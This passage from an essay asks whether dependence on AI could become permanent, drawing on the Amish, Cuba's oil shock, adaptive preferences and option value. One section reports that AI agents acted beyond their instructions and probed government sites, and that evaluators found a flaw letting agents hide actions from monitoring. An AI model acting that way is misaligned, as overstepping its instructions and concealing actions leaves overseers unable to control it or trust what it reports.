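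AI therefore helps much more with an early, voluntary return than with an emergency one. That is a good reason to use it now to record skills and train people, while there are still experts who can correct it.

### The Amish are still here

The Amish are evidence that people who refuse convenient technologies do not always lose out. They are a Christian group, mostly in the United States, who drive horse-drawn buggies and do not connect their homes to the public electricity grid. Researchers at Elizabethtown College in Pennsylvania estimate that their population in North America grew from about 178,000 in 2000 to about 411,000 in 2025, a rate that doubles it roughly every 20 years. Amish families are large, and about 85 per cent of their children join the church as adults. Stricter groups tend to keep more of their children than more relaxed ones.

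The Amish accept some technologies and reject others. Each local congregation, usually a few dozen families, has its own unwritten rules, and members must broadly agree on them before communion, which is held twice a year. When a new technology appears, a few members may try it while others watch how it affects family and church life. The congregation can then allow it, forbid it or allow it with conditions.

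Some Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had phones at home in the early 1900s, but the church told members to remove them in about 1910. Church leaders worried that phones would encourage gossip and that calls would replace visits. Congregations later accepted shared phones in small huts away from the house. A family could still ring a doctor or a vet, but having to walk to the phone made them less likely to ring a neighbour for a chat. Members are similarly allowed to ride in a car but not to own one.

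Because the whole congregation follows the rule, nobody misses calls that their neighbours are making. The Amish have in effect solved the collective trap, and by removing home phones, they showed that they can reverse a convenience after adopting it. The serious drawback is that people who break the rules after baptism can face shunning, in which other members limit their dealings with them.

The Amish also survive with a great deal of outside help. They use modern hospitals, hire drivers, and buy engines, cloth and medicines that they could not make. In many settlements most men no longer farm for a living, and many families sell furniture or building work to outsiders. They also rely on courts, police and an army they refuse to serve in. In 1972, the US Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish children to attend school beyond the eighth grade. Without that kind of tolerance,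 the Amish would have found it much harder to keep their way of life.

The example of the Amish therefore shows that abstainers need not die out, but not that they keep their influence. The Amish make up about one in 900 people in the United States and Canada, and they decide very little about how the rest live.

They would also be of limited use to a society trying to recover from dependence on AI. They could teach it to plough with horses, but not to run a power grid or give an anaesthetic, which are the skills a modern country would need first. To preserve those skills, some people in hospitals and power companies would have to keep working without AI, which could lead to deaths if AI did the work better. Abstaining from AI is also harder to police, because a congregation can see a car in a member's yard but not the software a supplier uses to fill an order.

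Over very long periods, small groups could matter more. If the Amish kept growing at their present rate, they would outnumber today's population of the United States and Canada in a little over 200 years. They almost certainly won't, because land is scarce, families may get smaller, and a population that size could not support itself by selling furniture to outsiders. But for dependence to last thousands of years, it would have to survive every minority that might outgrow the rest of the population.

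### Something usually interrupts

Wars, accidents and shortages have forced people to stop depending on technologies they had not planned to give up. When the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Cuba lost most of its cheap oil. Farmers trained oxen to replace idle tractors, and the government imported more than a million bicycles from China. Manuel Franco and colleagues (2013) found that Cubans lost an average of 5.5 kilograms between 1991 and 1995, and that deaths from diabetes and heart disease later fell.

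Japan had a different kind of shock. Nuclear reactors supplied roughly a quarter of its electricity before the Fukushima accident in March 2011. Operators then shut the reactors down one by one, and the country ran without nuclear power from September 2013 to August 2015.

A loss of supply or a public backlash could disrupt dependence on AI. A war over Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips, could cut off the supply of new hardware. A serious accident could turn voters against AI-run hospitals or power stations. The longer dependence lasts, the more chances there are for something to end it.

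But the change wasn't permanent in either country. As Cuba's economy recovered, people became less active and regained the weight. Japan has restarted some of its reactors. Both countries also had a fallback. Cuba still had oxen and people who could plough with them, and Japan had power stations that burned gas, coal and oil. A country without a fallback would have suffered much more from the same shock, and would have had more reason to restore the old system quickly.

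Short interruptions rarely make people give up a technology. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Some airlines wrote boarding passes by hand and some hospitals went back to paper until technicians had repaired the machines. In April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power for most of a day, and the debate afterwards was about making the grid more reliable. Such failures can even deepen dependence, because engineers learn from each one and the next becomes less likely.

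AI companies' own pauses in 2026 are a newer kind of interruption. In late September, OpenAI halted training of its latest models amid reports that its AI agents had acted beyond their instructions. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reports that this was the company's second halt in three months. The first followed a July cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI said it expected to pause again as AI developed.

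These pauses are evidence against the idea that competition makes all restraint impossible. OpenAI stopped its most advanced work although no law required it to, and while President Trump was saying that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". But according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* (2026), the September pause lasted only 11 days, and on 1 October OpenAI resumed training and internal use of its most advanced models.

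OpenAI's customers could keep using ChatGPT throughout the pauses, just as drivers keep their cars when a manufacturer stops designing next year's model. The pauses are therefore almost no evidence of whether people could manage without AI. Withdrawing a service people already use would be a much better test, but Italy's four-week block on ChatGPT in 2023 came too early to show how dependent people are today.

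OpenAI also used AI to end the pause. It had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown weaknesses, which the company then repaired. The pause probably made its systems more secure and another like it less likely. However, The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found a flaw that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

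### Which premises survive?

The argument for permanence needs all five of its premises, and each reply attacks only one or two of them.

| Reply | Premise it attacks | How well it works | Premises it leaves standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past alarms were wrong | Unused abilities decay | Well where schools keep teaching the skill | The other four |
| Dependence is division of labour | People can't notice and turn back | Only while some people still practise | The other four, including decay in most individuals |
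| Adoption is slow | People choose AI for nearly everything; people can't notice and turn back | Well for the next few decades | Decay, losses to abstainers, and no later disturbance |
| AI can teach | People can't notice and turn back | Well for an early return, badly in an emergency | The other four |
| Holdouts survive | Abstainers lose out | Well on survival, badly on influence | The other four |
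| Shocks interrupt | Nothing later disturbs the result | Well over long periods, if a fallback exists | The other four |

Liebowitz and Margolis would add that harmful lock-in is rare because someone can usually profit by ending it. The Dutch cyclists and American mothers also showed that people sometimes cut back without waiting for a shock. Both points are reasons to doubt that dependence is permanent, although neither is specific to AI.

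The replies most weaken the last premise, that nothing later disturbs the result. A permanent arrangement would have to withstand every shock and every growing minority, so the sceptics are right if even one of these overturns it. The replies do much less to weaken the more modest claim that most people could come to rely on AI in ways that would take decades to undo. That claim assumes that abilities decay and people keep choosing AI for many tasks, but it can be true even if some people abstain and later events eventually end the dependence.

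Three of the replies also depend on things people would have to maintain. Division of labour protects a society only if someone still practises the skill, AI can teach reliably only if someone can check the lessons, and a shock leads to recovery only if people still have an alternative to the technology.

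## Would it be a loss if nobody wanted to go back?

Maintaining old skills and alternatives costs money, and people who are happy with the replacements have little reason to pay for it. The more completely a society depends on a technology, the fewer people are likely to object, because critics adapt or die and their grandchildren have never known anything else. We can't tell from people's contentment whether the dependence is good for them, since they would probably be content either way.

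Suppose, with invented numbers, that a deeply dependent society has a 95 per cent chance of being content if the dependence is good for it and a 90 per cent chance if the dependence is bad. An observer who starts out thinking there is a 50 per cent chance that the dependence is good should raise that to only about 51 per cent on learning that the society is content. Learning that it is discontented should lower the chance to about 33 per cent, so discontent is much stronger evidence than contentment.

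People get used to inconvenience too. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a survey of two groups of Californian electricity customers, one with a much more reliable supply than the other. Customers chose among six combinations of reliability and price. In each group, about 60 per cent preferred the combination they already had, and fewer than 6 per cent preferred the other group's.

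### When everyone approves

Some philosophers think a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. On this view, a dependence that everyone endorses is not a trap, even if people could leave but never do. A collective trap is different because many of the people caught in it wish that nobody used the product. The philosophers' view is attractive partly because rejecting it seems to mean letting somebody overrule millions of people about their own lives.

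However, getting what one wants is not the same as feeling satisfied. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* distinguishes the standard version of this view, in which the world has to match a person's wishes, from a version in which she only has to believe that it does. Suppose people want their hospitals to be able to cope without AI and wrongly believe they could. On the standard version, they are worse off than they think, even if the AI never fails. But if they stop caring whether the hospitals could cope, the objection no longer applies, although the hospitals are no safer.

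### Sour grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they must be sour. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the social theorist Jon Elster wrote about adaptive preferences, wishes that people unconsciously adjust to fit what is available. He asked why a society should judge itself by how well it satisfies people's wishes if a lack of options has shaped them. He did not have the same objection to people who deliberately train themselves to want less, as Stoics do, because they know what they are doing.

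Elster proposed that a person's preference between two things should not reverse just because the available options have changed. Suppose a woman who could have AI write her letters prefers to write them herself. Years later she can no longer write well unaided, and says she prefers the AI's letters. Her preference fails Elster's test, unless she changed her mind because of something she learned from experience. It would have passed if she had preferred AI all along, or had become indifferent between the two. The test can't be applied to her grandchildren if they never had the choice, because they have no earlier preference to compare.

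One objection is that everyone's preferences depend on what was available. People tend to love the food and landscape they grew up with, and circumstances shape a hiker's pride in reading maps as much as a driver's fondness for satellite navigation. If that were enough to discount a preference, critics of comfort would have to discount their own preferences too. The philosopher Donald Bruckner argued in *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) that many adaptive preferences are rational, and that they should be judged by whether the person endorses them on reflection.

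This is a good reason not to dismiss adaptive preferences altogether, but they can still hide harm. The economist Amartya Sen cited a 1944 health survey carried out near Calcutta, the year after the Bengal famine. In the survey, 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows, who were among the most deprived people in the region. Doctors could have checked the widows' health, but it would be harder to find independent evidence of harm among people who relied on AI but were healthy, busy and well fed.

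People who have lived both ways are probably the best judges, and those who have scrubbed sheets by hand rarely want to do it again. But such people die out within a lifetime unless somebody keeps living the old way.

### Is comfort all that people want?

In 1974, the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel, while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe the experiences were real. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they do. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, put Nozick's case to 79 students, and 84 per cent chose reality.

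Those students were comparing the machine with the life they already had. De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, instead asked students to imagine learning that they had been in a machine all along and to choose whether to stay or leave. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that 54 per cent chose to leave when told nothing about their real lives, 13 per cent when told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent when told that they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco.

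The Monaco result is the most surprising, because those students could have had both reality and great wealth. De Brigard concludes that people are attached to the life they have had, real or virtual, and that refusing Nozick's machine is therefore not evidence that they value reality.

This claim is stronger than the experiment supports. Each group had only 24 students, so the true figure for the Monaco case could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Weijers notes that De Brigard did not put Nozick's original case to the same students. The students may also have been thinking of the friends and relatives they would lose by leaving, and Weijers accepts that this could make the attachment to the status quo look stronger than it is.

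Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, points out that reversing the case does not remove status quo bias, because the machine becomes the status quo. Weijers had tried to avoid this by asking students to choose for a stranger who had spent half his life in the machine and half outside it. The machine offered a much more enjoyable life, and about 55 per cent chose it. Rowland then made the two lives equally happy, and 73 of 81 people chose reality. They could not answer that both lives were equally good, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a serious mistake, but only one of the 73 wrote that it made no difference. These surveys suggest that most people place some value on reality, but many would give it up for enough pleasure.

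Relying on AI differs from living in a tank because the results are real. If AI designs a bridge, people can walk across it. Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the world whatever its user would have produced, and he was disturbed by the idea of machines living people's lives for them. His concern is closer to the worry about dependence on AI. A woman whose AI writes her letters and settles her quarrels gets real results but does little of the work herself. Surveys about the experience machine don't measure how much people would mind living that way.

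### Would people adopt it if they could see the whole result?

Bostrom and Ord devised the reversal test to detect an irrational preference for the status quo. If someone thinks increasing something, such as average intelligence, would be bad, Bostrom and Ord ask whether reducing it would be good. If she opposes both changes, she is claiming that the present level happens to be better than any level near it, and she should be able to explain why. Sometimes she can. For example, the United States might be sensible to keep its units of measurement because switching to metric would cost so much.

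We can apply the test to people's ability to navigate without GPS. Suppose a contented driver thinks it would be bad to spend time improving this ability, but would also hate to get worse. She has to explain why her present ability is about right, and could reasonably say that learning takes time and her phone nearly always works. A critic who thinks today's drivers should not get any worse, but does not want everyone to learn to navigate by the stars, also has to explain why the present level is about right.

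Their test can be adapted to ask instead whether a society without a convenience would adopt it, knowing the whole result. For example, citizens of a country with only paper maps might hear an honest account of satellite navigation. Ambulances would arrive sooner, and people with a poor sense of direction could travel alone. But most of the citizens' grandchildren would never learn to navigate, and some would be stranded if the satellites failed. The citizens would very probably accept, perhaps on condition that some sailors and rescue workers kept the skill.

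They might refuse a machine that wrote everything for them if it meant that hardly anyone could make an argument in writing without it. People often work out what they think by writing, so their descendants could become worse at judging what the machine wrote. But neither group of citizens would be neutral. They are used to managing on their own, just as the Californians were used to their electricity supply, so a refusal could reflect attachment to the status quo. Acceptance would be better evidence, because they would be choosing against what they were used to.

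Bostrom and Ord also have a double reversal test, meant to account for the drawbacks of change itself. In their example, poison in the water supply threatens to make everyone less intelligent, and people take a safe, affordable and permanent treatment that cancels the effect. Years later the poison starts to disappear, which will leave everyone more intelligent than before. Surely nobody should add more poison to prevent this. Bostrom and Ord conclude that there is a strong case for taking the treatment even if there had never been any poison.

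This reasoning is less convincing for skills that take a long time to learn. If a disease damaged everyone's sense of direction, people might take lessons to compensate, and they would not want to forget those lessons once the disease had gone. But they would already have spent the time, and wanting to keep a skill does not show that it is worth hundreds of hours to acquire. Clarke (2016) argues more generally that the reversal test is useful in fewer situations than Bostrom and Ord recognise.

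### Dystopias that people want

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, describes an unrecoverable dystopia as a world in which civilisation survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". An EA Forum entry sets out his three types, which depend on how many of the people living there want it:

- In an enforced dystopia, some people want it and impose it on the rest, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.
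- In an undesired dystopia, nobody wants it but nobody can end it alone. In an example by the writer Scott Alexander, everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who refuses.
- In a desired dystopia, most people want it.

If a comfortable dependence were bad enough to count as a dystopia, it would be a desired one. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* is the best-known fictional example of a desired dystopia. The New Atlantis' *Do We Want Dystopia?* (2020) argues that the novel's world, where entertainment and drugs have eliminated boredom and sorrow, matches some of people's deepest aspirations. People could also stop wanting such a life. If the AI began to fail, for example, they might want to leave and find that they couldn't.

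Whether a pleasant world can be a dystopia depends partly on one's moral theory. The EA Forum entry describes a world where everyone lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. A classical utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible, might call this world a dystopia if it were permanent, because people could have had far better lives. Many others would find it odd to call it terrible.

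The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an advanced society of machines in which nobody is conscious, so nobody benefits from its achievements. Most forms of comfort are different, since people are there to enjoy them. Rejecting technology is not necessarily safe either. *The Precipice* lists a world that renounces technological progress for ever among its "desired dystopias", because people there would be unable to prevent some natural disasters.

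### A good life without necessary effort

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) explores how life could still be good if nobody needed to make an effort. In what he calls a "solved world", machines can do everything better than people, so paid work disappears. Many leisure activities lose their practical purpose too. People don't need to exercise if a pill keeps them fit, or to study if a machine can put the knowledge directly into their brains.

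Bostrom argues that much of what makes life good could remain. People could still feel pleasure, appreciate beauty and do things for their own sake. They could also set themselves goals that machines can't achieve for them. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a robot that drops it in wouldn't help. People might also keep traditions or promises that require them to do something in person.

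This is a good reply to anyone who thinks effort is worthwhile only when it is necessary. People already climb mountains that have a railway to the top. But this doesn't mean a society can let its abilities disappear. A golfer has to be able to swing a club, and someone who has never learned to follow a proof can't enjoy working one out. Bostrom also assumes that the machines work and that society has solved its political problems. People who depend on less reliable machines could be just as contented but much less safe.

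### What is a way back worth?

People who expect never to go back may still have good reason to pay to keep the option open. Economists call this option value, which Burton Weisbrod described in 1964 using the example of a national park. The park's owner can charge visitors, but not people who never visit yet value being able to. The park might therefore close even if it is worth more to the public than it costs to run.

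The same can happen to a fallback. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a bank counter costs £50,000 a year to run. A thousand customers would pay £5 each to use it, and another 99,000 people would pay £1 each to keep it available. The counter is worth £104,000 to them together, but the bank could collect only £5,000 from its users, so it closes the counter.

Another reason, which the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher gave in 1974, is that people may learn something after making a choice they can't undo. Suppose there is a one in five chance that people will discover in 20 years that relying on AI has harmed them. If going back would then be worth 30 to them, keeping that option open is worth 6 on average. If keeping it open means giving up 2, they should do so, even though they will probably never use it.

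That calculation assumes that people would notice the harm and act on it. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the option would be worth 0.6, less than it costs. Manuals and spare equipment are therefore of little use to a society too contented to notice what it has lost. It would also need some people who still lived or worked without the technology and could tell the others what they were missing.

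Keeping the ability to go back takes time and can make services worse. A doctor who works without AI to stay in practice may miss a growth that the AI would have marked. If 600,000 pupils a year each spent ten hours learning to navigate, that would take six million hours they could have spent on something else. Teaching one pupil in a hundred would take only 60,000 hours and might provide enough people for emergencies and for training others. But the other 99 would not be able to find their own way, even if they later wanted to.
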